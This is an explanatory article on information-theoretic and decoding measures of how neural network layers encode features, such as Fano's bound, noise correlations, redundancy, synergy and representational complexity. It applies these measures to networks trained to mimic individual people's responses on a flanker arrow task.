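A decoder can also do better in one layer than in another because it has more units to read. Suppose it has to tell left from right, and each unit's average activation differs between the two by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the units vary independently and normally, the best weighted sum is right 66% of the time with 64 units, 79% with 256 and 95% with 1,024, although no unit is more informative.

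In practice the gain is often smaller. Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues (2022) report in *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* that neurons with similar tuning tend to vary together, so the information in a population levels off as the population grows. The same could happen in the arrow networks if moving the flock shifts many units at once.

In the arrow networks, decoding improved sharply between the second and third layers. The number of channels also doubles there, from 64 to 128, so width may account for part of the improvement. The third, fourth and fifth layers have 128 channels each, which makes them easier to compare, provided that similar numbers of those channels are active. Decoding from the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer would allow a fair comparison across all the layers.

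### Putting both measures on one scale

Single-unit information is in bits and decoding accuracy is a percentage. Fano's inequality connects them by giving the least information that the decoder's answers must carry at a given accuracy. In the form given by Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, it is

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

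Here Y is the true direction, Ŷ is the decoder's answer, e is the error rate and K is the number of possible directions. Someone who knows the decoder's answer can find the true direction by asking two questions. The first is whether the answer is right, which has an uncertainty of H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits. If the answer is wrong, the second is which of the other K − 1 directions is correct, which adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

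For four equally likely directions and an accuracy of 97%, the steps are as follows:

1. H₂(0.03) is 0.194 bits.
2. The second term is 0.03 × log₂ 3, or 0.048 bits.
3. The remaining uncertainty about the direction is therefore at most 0.242 bits.
4. The full uncertainty was 2 bits, so the decoder's answers carry at least 2 − 0.242 = 1.76 bits.
5. The decoder has access only to the layer's activations, so by the data processing inequality the layer carries at least 1.76 bits too.

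Dividing by the 2-bit maximum gives 0.88, on the same scale as the 0.41 of a perfect detector for one direction and the 0.05 of the noisy unit described earlier. Other accuracies convert like this:

| Decoding accuracy | Minimum information (bits) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 97% | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 1.90 | 0.95 |

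The decoder's answers carry exactly this minimum if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong directions, and more if the errors follow a pattern. For example, a decoder with 75% accuracy that confuses left only with right, and up only with down, provides 1.19 bits rather than 0.79. To capture such patterns, researchers can calculate the mutual information directly from the confusion matrix, the table of true against decoded values. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* did this for touch and normalised the result by the entropy of the stimuli.

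Both methods give only a lower bound on the information in the layer. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, warn that the Fano bound can be a vast underestimate. A high bound alongside low single-unit scores is good evidence that the layer as a whole carries more information than any single unit. A low bound doesn't rule this out, because the decoder may have missed information. With K classes, the bound also cannot exceed log₂ K, or 2 bits for four directions, however clearly the layer separates them.

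### The ceiling problem

When accuracy is close to 100%, it barely changes with further changes in the layer. Suppose the scores for two directions are 10 standard deviations apart in one layer and 6 in the next. The separation has shrunk by 40%, but accuracy has fallen only from almost exactly 100% to 99.9%, which would probably not show up in a test set of a few hundred images.

This makes it harder to infer a distributed code from a dissociation. If every unit keeps its preferred direction but becomes less reliable, average single-unit information falls while decoding accuracy may stay near the ceiling. The code would then be noisier but no more distributed. Jaffe and colleagues report that decoding "remained high" in the later layers, but the separation between directions could still have grown or shrunk considerably.

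In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a linear probe to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones during a language model's training. The probe's accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the next 33,000 steps. Because accuracy this close to its ceiling could hide further changes, Reblitz-Richardson added increasing amounts of random noise to the test activations and recorded the noise level at which accuracy dropped below 60%.

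This measure can distinguish representations with similar probe accuracy. After further training on each of three collections of text, the model's best probe accuracy was 74% or 75%. But the probes tolerated an average noise level of 5.6 after the model was trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 6.9 and 7.4 for the two collections of natural text. The test used only five noise levels, so these averages are fairly coarse.

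Activations in the model's late layers were about eight times as large as in its early ones, so the same noise disturbed them much less. Late layers at first seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones, but only about twice as robust after Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's activations. Noise tolerance also combines the margin between the classes with the number of units that repeat the same information. In the arrow networks, adding noise to the rescaled activations would avoid most of the scale problem, but the wider layers would still have an advantage.

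### Testing across contexts

The images in an ordinary test set are new, but they are of the same kinds as those in the training set. The incongruent images combine 12 pairings of target and flanker direction with seven layouts, for 84 combinations, so 2,500 images include about 30 of each. Nearly every test image therefore closely resembles some training images.

A cross-context test measures how well a decoder works under conditions absent from its training. Jaffe and colleagues trained a decoder on images with one layout and tested it on the other six, then repeated this for every layout and averaged the results. They did the same for flanker direction and for horizontal and vertical position. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines abstract representations by this kind of generalisation.

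Plain accuracy doesn't show whether a layer represents "left" the same way in every layout. Suppose a layer has 28 units, each active for only one direction in one layout. An ordinary decoder would score 100% by giving weight to all seven "left" units to detect left. A decoder trained only on crosses would learn nothing about the units for other layouts, so it would score at chance on them. If the units instead responded to direction in any layout, both decoders would score 100%.

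Testing whether a decoder generalises across contexts does not separate tuned codes from distributed ones. A code spread over hundreds of units passes if the same decoding weights work in every context. Bernardi and colleagues found that representations in the monkey hippocampus and prefrontal cortex were both abstract and high-dimensional, so good generalisation is not evidence of a simple code.

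A decoding score below chance can also show that neurons carry information. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* trained a decoder to tell whether a player in a prey-chasing game was on the left or right of the screen. The decoder was right 73% of the time when applied to the prey the player was chasing, but only 32% of the time for the other prey. Chance was 50%, so the neurons still carried information about the other prey's side, but in a reversed form.

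The choice of contexts can also affect the score. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averaged over 36 ways of dividing eight conditions into training and test sets. In the arrow task's test for flanker direction, if the flankers point down in all the incongruent training images, the target never does, so the decoder has no examples of a down-pointing target. If all the incongruent combinations are equally common, a third of the test images have a down-pointing target, and no decoder trained this way can score above 67%. Jaffe and colleagues reported about 60% in the deepest layers. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the missing direction, although they attributed the low score to the flankers' influence on the network.

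## Why a layer can decode well when its units say little

Several arrangements of units allow a feature to be decoded accurately even though each unit carries little information about it, and not all of them are distributed codes. Small invented examples show exactly how these arrangements differ. Except in examples with four directions, the feature has two equally common values, left and right, so each unit can carry at most 1 bit of information about it.

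### Pooling weak units

Suppose each unit in a layer is slightly more active for left than for right, but also varies for reasons unrelated to the arrow. The sensitivity index d′ measures how well a unit separates the two directions. It is the difference between the unit's mean activations for left and right, divided by the standard deviation of its activation within each direction. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the best threshold on the activation gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

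A unit with d′ = 0.2 allows 54% accuracy and carries about 0.007 bits. If 256 such units vary independently, adding their activations multiplies the difference between the means by 256 but the standard deviation by only 16, the square root of 256. The sum therefore has a d′ of 3.2 and allows 94.5% accuracy.

Neuroscientists call the unrelated variation noise. *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) uses the term for any variation that the stimulus of interest doesn't explain, including predictable interference from other stimuli. In this sense, the flock's position and layout are noise for a unit in the arrow networks, even though each network always gives the same activations for the same image.

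Wide trained networks do seem to average in this way. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of the units in an image network's last hidden layer and silenced the rest, without retraining. Of the layer's 512 or 1,024 units, about 50 were enough to fit the training images almost perfectly when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Sorting photographs took about 100 units for 10 classes and about 200 for 100 classes. With larger subsets, the gap between the test error and its limit shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units kept, which is the same rate that averaging independent estimates would produce. The effect appeared only if training penalised large weights and continued until the network made no errors on the training images.

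It is debatable whether pooled units form a distributed code. An observer has to read many of them to identify the direction. But each unit has a stable preference, so a researcher could still sort the units into "left" and "right" groups, as in a simple tuned code.

### Shared noise

As mentioned earlier, averaging works less well when the units vary together. The noise correlation ρ between two units is the correlation between their activations across images that show the same direction. If all pairs of units have the same ρ and every unit has the same d′, written δ, then the sum of n units has

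d′² = nδ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As units are added, the growing difference between the means raises the numerator, but the shared noise raises the denominator just as fast, so adding units can't average that noise away. With δ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, 256 units have a d′ of only 0.62 and are right 62% of the time. An infinite number of units would do barely better, since d′² can't exceed δ²/ρ, or 0.4.

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give an equivalent formula for neurons that either fire or stay silent. They put the crossover at about 1/ρ neurons, where ρ is the correlation. A typical correlation in the cortex and retina is 0.1, which puts the crossover at only ten neurons. In their example, d′² reaches 9 with 100 correlated neurons and 10 with 1,000. If the neurons were independent, it would reach 100 and 1,000.

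But the outcome depends on how the units are tuned. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish noise correlation from signal correlation, which is the similarity between two neurons' tuning. Noise does most harm when both correlations have the same sign, because a shared fluctuation then looks like a change in the stimulus. If 128 of the 256 units prefer left and 128 prefer right, with the noise correlation still at 0.1 for every pair, a decoder can subtract one group's total from the other's, which removes the shared noise and keeps the signal. Its accuracy is 95.4%, slightly higher than with independent noise. Single-unit information is identical in both layers, so we cannot use it to predict whether pooling will give 62% or 95% accuracy.

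Most of the animal recordings that Panzeri and colleagues review show correlations between neurons that harm decoding. Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding*, recorded from two motion areas in anaesthetised marmosets while dots moved left or right. Linear decoders did better when the researchers shuffled the trials, which removes the correlations but keeps each neuron's tuning. On the unshuffled data, decoders that had learned the correlations generally beat decoders that ignored them.

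One type of shared noise changes a layer's responses exactly as a small change in the stimulus would, so it limits any decoder, whatever its weights. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the limit for a continuous stimulus, such as an angle. The noise reduces the linear Fisher information (a measure of how finely a linear decoder can distinguish nearby values) from I₀ to I₀/(1 + εI₀), where ε is the strength of the noise. The remaining information can't exceed 1/ε, however many neurons the population has. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of such a limit among hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice.

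An artificial network could have a similar limit if blur in the images made some left arrows look like right ones, because all its units would then share the same error.

### A few detectors in a wide layer

A layer can also have a low average because most of its units do something else. For example, a layer of 128 units might have four perfect detectors, one for each of four directions, and 124 units unrelated to direction. Each detector scores 0.41 after normalisation, so the layer's mean is 4 × 0.41/128, or 0.013. A linear decoder that uses only the four detectors is still right every time.

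This code is as local as it could be, yet its mean score is low. The mean can also fall from one layer to the next without the code becoming more distributed. If an earlier layer of the same width had 40 perfect detectors, ten for each direction, its mean would be 0.127. Going from 40 detectors to four would cut the mean by 90%, while decoding would stay at 100%. Jaffe and colleagues inferred a distributed code from a similar gap between single-unit scores and decoding, so the inference needs evidence that the remaining information is not concentrated in a few units.

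### Rotating the axes

Conversely, a local code can become distributed while the mean information per unit barely changes. Suppose the local code has four units, x₁ to x₄, each of which is equally often +1 and −1. The first is +1 for left and −1 for right, and the other three are independent of direction and of each other. The mean information about direction is 0.25 bits per unit, and the maximum is 1 bit.

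Now mix the units with a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones whose rows are all at right angles to each other. The new units are:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
- y₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
- y₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
- y₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

This mixing rotates or reflects the activation space, so it leaves every distance between images unchanged. A linear decoder recovers the direction perfectly, since (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/2 equals x₁. But no new unit identifies the direction reliably by itself. Each can take five values:

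| Value of y₁ | Share of images | Chance that the target points left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 0 | 3/8 | 50% |
| −1 | 1/4 | 25% |
| −2 | 1/16 | 0% |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.78 bits, so the unit carries 0.22 bits, as does each of the others. The maximum across units has dropped from 1 bit to 0.22, while the mean has dropped only from 0.25 to 0.22.

The mean falls somewhat more in wider layers. If a layer of n units starts with one perfect unit and n − 1 unrelated ones, the same kind of mixing leaves each unit with ½ log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits. For 64 units, the mean falls from 0.016 to 0.011 bits and the maximum falls by almost 99%. As the layer grows, the fall in the mean approaches 28%.

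The mean single-unit information is so insensitive to rotation because a weakly tuned unit's information is roughly proportional to its squared d′. Rotation preserves the sum over units of the squared difference between each unit's two class means. If the noise is the same along every axis, rotation therefore spreads the information over more units without changing the total much, and averaging over the layer hides the spreading. A large fall in the mean suggests some other change, such as a loss of duplicate detectors or an increase in noise. Researchers can test whether real layers depend on their own axes by rotating the activations.

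### Cancelling noise

Two units that each carry little or no information about a variable can together determine it exactly. Let s be +1 for left and −1 for right, and let n be unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10. One unit's activation is s + n and the other's is n. The first unit has a d′ of 0.2, so a decoder using it alone is right 54% of the time, and it carries 0.007 bits about s. The second carries no information about s. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves s, so a linear decoder using both units makes no errors.

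Statisticians call the second unit a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction to warn against reading a decoder's weights as a measure of importance. The weights here are 1 and −1, so reading them that way would suggest that both units represent the arrow equally. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives the same warning for classification and adds that common explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from units that are associated with the answer.

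For images with the same arrow direction, the noise in the two units is perfectly correlated. This would be the worst possible case for identical units, but it helps here because only one of the units follows the arrow. In intermediate cases, correlation can help or hurt. Suppose two units have d′ values of 0.2 and 0.1. With independent noise, the best linear decoder is right 54.5% of the time. A noise correlation of 0.5 lowers this to 54.0%, and a correlation of 0.99 raises it to 64%. For these two units, a positive correlation improves on independent noise only when it is above 0.8. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) finds the same pattern in a more general model, with a threshold that rises as the neurons' tuning becomes more alike.

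### XOR and the limits of linear decoders

In the last arrangement, each of two units is on for half of the images. The target points left if exactly one of them is on, and right if both are on or both are off. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). The two units together carry the full bit of information about the target's direction, but either unit alone carries none, because left and right remain equally likely whether that unit is on or off.

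A linear decoder cannot extract that bit. The four combinations of on and off form the corners of a square, with the two "left" corners diagonally opposite each other. A straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. XOR alone therefore does not produce the dissociation, because linear decoding is also poor.

More generally, perfect linear decoding is impossible unless at least one unit's mean activation differs between the classes. The proof is short:

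1. Suppose that a decoder with weights w and constant b gives every left image a positive score, w · x + b, and every right image a negative one.
2. The average score over left images is then positive: w · μ_L + b > 0, where μ_L lists the units' mean activations for left.
3. Likewise, w · μ_R + b < 0 for right.
4. Subtracting gives w · (μ_L − μ_R) > 0.
5. If every unit had the same mean for left and right, the left side would be zero. So at least one unit's mean must differ.

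With four directions, the same argument applies to the difference between the two scores for each pair of directions. A unit with different means for two directions carries some information about direction, so a layer with perfect linear decoding can't have a mean information of exactly zero. But we can bring the mean as close to zero as we like by increasing the noise in the cancelling pair of units, which makes both units less informative and leaves the decoder perfect.

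The theorem doesn't cover decoders that are merely very accurate. Suppose a unit's activation is +1 on 97% of left images and about −32 on the other 3%, with the signs reversed for right. Its mean is zero for both directions, yet a threshold at zero gives 97% accuracy. Fitting a decoder in the usual way would not find that threshold, though. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a network's activations, proves that if the classes have equal means, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Support vector machines and logistic regression both minimise convex losses. With enough training images, a support vector machine would give this unit no weight and would also score at chance on XOR rather than at 75%.

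Differences in correlation can also carry information when the mean responses are equal. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe two neurons whose responses tend to change in the same direction for one stimulus and in opposite directions for the other. XOR is the extreme case, in which the units always agree for right and always disagree for left.

### Redundancy, synergy and why sums miscount

Adding up the information in a layer's units can overestimate or underestimate the information in the whole layer. For the 256 weak units, the sum is 1.84 bits, nearly twice the entropy of the feature. The whole layer carries about 0.8 bits if the noise is independent and 0.07 bits if all the units have the same preference and a noise correlation of 0.1. For XOR, the sum is zero, but the units together carry 1 bit.

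Adding up the information in each unit overestimates the layer's total when units are redundant, because it counts shared information more than once. It underestimates the total when units are synergistic, meaning that some information is available only from reading several of them together. Even units with independent noise are redundant if they have the same tuning, so if 200 of them already indicate "left", one more adds little information.

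A rough correction assumes that units share information at random, so that each new unit repeats information from earlier ones only as often as chance predicts. *Independent neurons representing a finite set of stimuli* considers this case. If an average unit carries a fraction y of the entropy H, then n units carry H(1 − (1 − y)ⁿ). For the 256 weak units with independent noise, this formula gives 0.84 bits, close to the true 0.8. It fails badly for the correlated units and for XOR, because neither shares information at random.

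The sum of individual cells' information can still be a useful predictor of the total in a real population. Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2018), in *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population*, recorded up to 189 cells at once from salamander and guinea pig retinas while a dark bar wandered across the field of view. A linear decoder followed the bar closely, but its performance levelled off beyond about 70 cells, a sign of redundancy. Groups with the same number of cells varied widely in how much information they carried. Among groups matched by the sum of their cells' individual information, the best and worst differed by only 8% on average. The relation between this sum and the group's total information was consistent, though far from one to one.

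### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition tries to measure redundancy and synergy separately. For two units it splits their joint information about a feature Y into four parts, called atoms:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The information in X₁ alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and similarly for X₂. Subtracting both single-unit values from the joint information therefore leaves synergy minus redundancy. Ordinary mutual information gives only this difference, so a result of zero could mean that synergy and redundancy are both absent or that they are equally large.

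Unique and synergistic information correspond loosely to simple tuned codes and distributed codes. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) associates unique information with specialised encoding in single neurons and synergistic information with distributed representation. Redundant information uses units less efficiently but makes the network more robust.

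With more units, information can be available in many more ways. For example, the same information may be available both from unit 3 alone and from units 1 and 2 together. Ehrlich and colleagues count 7,579 atoms for five units and over 7.8 million for six. Five units have only 31 mutual information values, which are too few to determine the atoms, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed several that give different answers.

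No definition has every property one might want. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three of these properties conflict: no atom is negative, relabelling the feature's values changes nothing, and a chain rule holds for features with several components. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) discusses a simple case in which the atoms sum to more than the total information. Two units are independent coin flips, a third is their XOR, and the feature is the state of all three. The total is 2 bits, because any two units determine the third. But each unit's state is available either from that unit or from the other two together, which makes three atoms of 1 bit each, or 3 bits. A decomposition that avoids this overcount has to give up one of the other requirements. *Multivariate Partial Information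 Decomposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for three or more units.

### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues turned the decomposition into a single number for a layer. They asked how many units an observer must read at the same time, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the feature. For each atom α, they define the degree of synergy m(α) as the size of the smallest group of units that provides it. An atom available from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together has m = 1. Representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by the information Π(α) in each atom:

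C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X;Y).

It is 1 if single units provide all the information, and it equals the number of units if nothing is available without reading the whole layer. Some of the codes that Ehrlich and colleagues worked out show the range:

| Code | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Four values, one on/off unit for each | 1 |
| Four values as two binary digits, with two copies of each digit | 1.21 |
| Sixteen values as four binary digits | 1.67 |
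| XOR of two units with eight activation levels each | 1.89 |
| The same rule extended to three units | 2.83 |

Identifying one of the sixteen values takes all four units, but each unit alone narrows down the options, so the average stays below 2. The XOR codes fall slightly short of 2 and 3 because of how Ehrlich and colleagues chose to define redundancy.

They then applied the measure to the trained networks mentioned earlier, which have only a few activation levels. The first recognises handwritten MNIST digits and has three consecutive layers of five units each. It averaged 95.1% accuracy on new images across 20 training runs. The complexity of the digit information fell during training and was lower in each successive five-unit layer. The second network sorts small CIFAR10 photographs into ten categories and classified 69% of new images correctly. In its two five-unit layers, the complexity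 was level at first, fell after about ten passes through the training images and ended close to the minimum of 1, with a lower value in the later layer.

This is a trend towards information that single units can provide. One possible explanation is that the output layer, with one unit for each class, pulls the earlier layers towards a local code. But when the researchers gave the MNIST network a binary output code with a complexity of 1.46, the complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly early in training and still ended below that value.

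The trend also depends on the measure and the images used. A measure by Reing and colleagues, which averages ordinary information over groups of each size, fell only at the start of training and did not order the layers. In networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels, complexity peaked at about the time the networks began to fit those labels. It then fell for the training images but stayed substantially higher for the test images.

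The full calculation is practical for at most five units. Ehrlich and colleagues tried two ways around this limit, random selection and merging, and recommend only the second. Picking five units at random from a wider layer can underestimate complexity, because it misses synergy among larger groups, or overestimate it, because it counts information as synergistic even if an unselected unit provides it alone. Merging units into groups of d gives bounds on the true complexity, which must lie between the grouped value and d times that value. With pairs, a grouped value of 1.2 means that the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4. Reducing a layer of 128 units to five would take groups of 26, which would make the bounds so wide that they would be almost uninformative.

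### Averages that work for wide layers

A more recent method avoids the atoms altogether. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, showed that two useful averages follow from ordinary mutual information, whichever definition of redundancy one prefers. The degree of redundancy is the number of single units that can each provide an average piece of information:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y).

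The degree of vulnerability is the number of units that an average piece of information cannot do without:

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other units) / I(X;Y).

Three identical copies of the feature give r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0. If the feature is the XOR of three units, r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3. Both averages are zero when any two of three units can provide the information but none can alone, so the two are not opposites. The groups of units that Doimo and colleagues found may work like this, with many groups sufficient and no single unit sufficient or necessary.

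The degree of redundancy also has a simple relation to the average that Jaffe and colleagues used. For a layer of n units, rearranging the formula gives

mean normalised information = (r̄/n) × I(X;Y)/H(Y).

When decoding is nearly perfect, the last factor is close to 1, so the mean is close to r̄/n, the share of the layer's units that can each provide an average piece of information. The mean does not distinguish between each of those units providing a lot and many providing a little. The four detectors among 128 units have an r̄ of 1.6. The rotated units have an r̄ of 0.9, but there are only four of them, so their mean is much higher even though their code is the distributed one. Adding unrelated units lowers the mean without changing r̄, because it increases n.

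Gutknecht and colleagues calculated both averages for an MNIST network much like that of Ehrlich and colleagues. In every run, redundancy ended higher in the two later five-unit layers than in the first, and vulnerability fell during training in every layer. A representational complexity of 1 could mean that one unit holds the information or that many units each hold a copy. The two averages help distinguish these cases, and here the layers moved towards having copies. Silencing a unit also tended to reduce accuracy more when its individual vulnerability was higher (a rank correlation of 0.72).

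The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of units, but both formulas still need the information in a whole layer, which is hard to estimate for the reasons given earlier. Gutknecht and colleagues analyzed up to 2,048 activations in a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, and found that vulnerability was essentially zero in every layer. With so many activations, losing any one of them probably leaves enough information to identify each training image, regardless of the type of code.

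Averages can also hide a mixture of codes. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example in which one bit of the feature is the XOR of two units, and two other units each hold a copy of a second bit. Both averages are then 1, as they would be if a single unit held both bits. Calculating the averages separately for each pair reveals the difference.

In language models, researchers have so far mainly studied pairs of components. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured redundancy and synergy over time between all pairs of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that removing the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks. These measurements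 concern the heads' own activity over time rather than a labelled feature such as an arrow's direction. The warning from Ehrlich and colleagues about small samples of units also applies here, because information that looks synergistic in a pair may be available from a third head alone.

### The arrangements compared

The table gives normalised information, r̄ and v̄ for each arrangement. The maximum is the best single guide to the verdict in these examples, but it can't distinguish weak units that share a preference from units that mix several features.

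| Arrangement | Mean information | Maximum information | Linear decoding | r̄ | v̄ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 weak units, independent noise | 0.007 | 0.007 | 94.5% | 2.3 | 0.4 | Tuned units, but readable only in large numbers |
| 256 weak units, same preference, noise correlation 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 62% | 28 | 0.03 | Same tuning, but no dissociation |
| 4 detectors among 128 units (four directions) | 0.013 | 0.41 | 100% | 1.6 | 0 | Local |
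| 1 perfect unit and 3 unrelated ones | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Local |
| The same 4 units after rotation | 0.22 | 0.22 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.5 | Distributed |
| Noise-cancelling pair | 0.004 | 0.007 | 100% | 0.007 | 2.0 | Distributed over two units |
| XOR pair | 0 | 0 | 75% at most | 0 | 2 | Distributed, but a linear decoder can't read it |

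## The flanker-task networks: the gap observed and interpreted

In tasks like Lost in Migration, people respond more slowly and make more errors when the flankers point a different way from the target. Psychologists call these differences congruency effects and use them to study how well someone can ignore distractions. To explain these effects by how a visual system processes the images, Jaffe and colleagues trained each network to reproduce one person's responses, including the delays and mistakes, rather than to give the right answer. They found the gap between single-unit information and population decoding when they examined the layers of the trained networks.

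### Fitting a network to one person

The data came from 75 users of Lumosity, an online platform for cognitive training, aged 23 to 87. Each had completed at least 25,000 trials after their first 49 games. For each person, Jaffe and colleagues trained a separate network on 16,250 trials, used another 3,750 to monitor the training and kept 5,000 for the analyses.

Each network receives an image of 128 × 128 pixels and produces four numbers, one for each possible response. These feed into a linear ballistic accumulator, a standard model of quick decisions, which turns them into a response and a response time:

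1. The network's output for response k is its average drift rate v_k, the speed at which evidence for that response builds up.
2. On each trial, the model draws the actual rate d_k from a normal distribution with mean v_k and a standard deviation of 1. It also draws a starting amount of evidence a_k at random between 0 and A.
3. The evidence for each response grows at its own constant rate, and the first to reach a threshold b determines the response.
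4. The response time is t₀ + (b − a_k)/d_k, where t₀ covers seeing the image and pressing the key.

For example, with a threshold of 2, a starting amount of 0.5 and a rate of 3, the evidence takes 0.5 seconds to reach the threshold. If t₀ is 0.2 seconds, the response time is 0.7 seconds.

Jaffe and colleagues fitted the network's weights together with the decision model's parameters b, A and t₀, so a person's response times could influence the weights in every layer. In earlier models of this kind, the network was usually trained on the task first and the decision model was fitted afterwards.

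The fitted networks reproduced many differences between people. Across the 75 person-network pairs, the correlation was 0.99 for average response time and 0.91 for accuracy. For the congruency effect, it was 0.77 on response time and 0.92 on accuracy. The drift rates explain both effects. When the flankers disagreed with the target, the networks gave the target's direction a lower average rate, which slowed responses. They also gave the flankers' direction a higher rate than wrong directions had in congruent images, which caused more errors.

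The 75 networks are not fully independent, because they all started from the same random seed. Their first two layers also started from the weights of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. The results hold across many people's data, but a peculiarity of this shared starting point could appear in every network. Jaffe and colleagues left out ten further training runs that failed.

### From the first layer to the last

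Jaffe and colleagues tracked target direction through the network by applying the measures described earlier to the incongruent images among the 5,000 held-out trials. The table shows the pattern averaged across the 75 networks.

| Layer | Units | Decoding of target direction | Mean information per unit | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 64 | 27% | low | low |
| Conv2 | 64 | below 50% | rising | rising slightly |
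| Conv3 | 128 | above 90% | rising | rising slightly |
| Conv4 | 128 | at least 97% | highest of the convolutional layers | rising slightly |
| Conv5 | 128 | high | falling | rising sharply |
| Conv6 | 256 | high | falling | rising sharply |
| Fully connected | 1,024 | high | rising sharply | falling sharply |

The two measures rise together up to Conv4. The gap appears in Conv5 and Conv6, where the average unit carries less information about the target, although a decoder can still recover the target's direction from the layer.

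The mix of unit types changed at the same point. The share of units selective for one direction grew steadily from Conv2 to Conv4, and most of these were selective (+), which means they were more active for that direction. From Conv4 to Conv6, the share of selective (+) units fell, while the shares of selective (−) units and of complex units, which have no clear preference, both rose.

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a layer's activity varies along. For each image, Jaffe and colleagues first subtracted the average activations for images with the same target direction. They then calculated the covariance matrix of what was left. Its eigenvalues λᵢ give the variance along each of a set of uncorrelated axes, and the participation ratio is

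PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and K if it is spread equally over K axes. Two axes with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second axis contributes little of the variance.

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that separate groups of tuned units represent target direction in the middle layers and that a more distributed, higher-dimensional code takes over in Conv5 and Conv6. They compared this change with the cortex, where neurons with pure selectivity become rarer and neurons with mixed selectivity more common in higher areas.

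The trend reverses in the fully connected layer. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the task strongly constrains this layer to select the correct direction, since the four drift rates are computed directly from it. But two details of the method could also raise its single-unit scores. First, its units have a single activation per image, so no map has to be reduced to its highest value, a step that can hide information about the target. Second, dropout randomly silences half of this layer's units at each training step. A network that relied on only a few of them would often fail, so dropout favours copying the target direction into many units, which would raise the average score.

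### Flankers, layout and position

Similarly, decoding of flanker direction was poor in the early layers, good in the middle ones and somewhat worse in the later ones. Single-unit information about it rose and fell much more steeply. The layout of the flock showed the same pattern. Decoding of the flock's horizontal and vertical position kept improving until the second-to-last layer, then dropped slightly.

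Jaffe and colleagues saw this as further evidence of a change from tuned units to a distributed code. This evidence is weaker than the result for the target, because decoding of the flankers also fell. Some of the drop in single-unit information could come from the network discarding information about the flankers rather than spreading it over more units.

Muratore and colleagues had interpreted a similar rise and fall in this way. They measured how much information single units in VGG-16 carry about simple properties of photographs. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth, and both then fell steeply. They called this "pruning" and argued that the network removes such details once it has used them to build more complex features. But they did not decode contrast or orientation from whole layers, so their results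 don't show whether the information disappeared or spread across many units.

They did use both measures for the category of the pictured object, the feature that VGG-16 learned to report, and found no gap. Single-unit information stayed low for about half of the network's depth and then rose, and decoding accuracy from groups of units rose with it. So not every image network shows a gap in its later layers for the feature it has to report.

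Muratore and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and gave all later layers random weights. Information about contrast then kept growing through the random convolutional layers, so training caused the fall seen in the fully trained network. The same control in an arrow network, with random weights after Conv4, would show whether the fall in target information is also learned or would happen in any layers of that shape.

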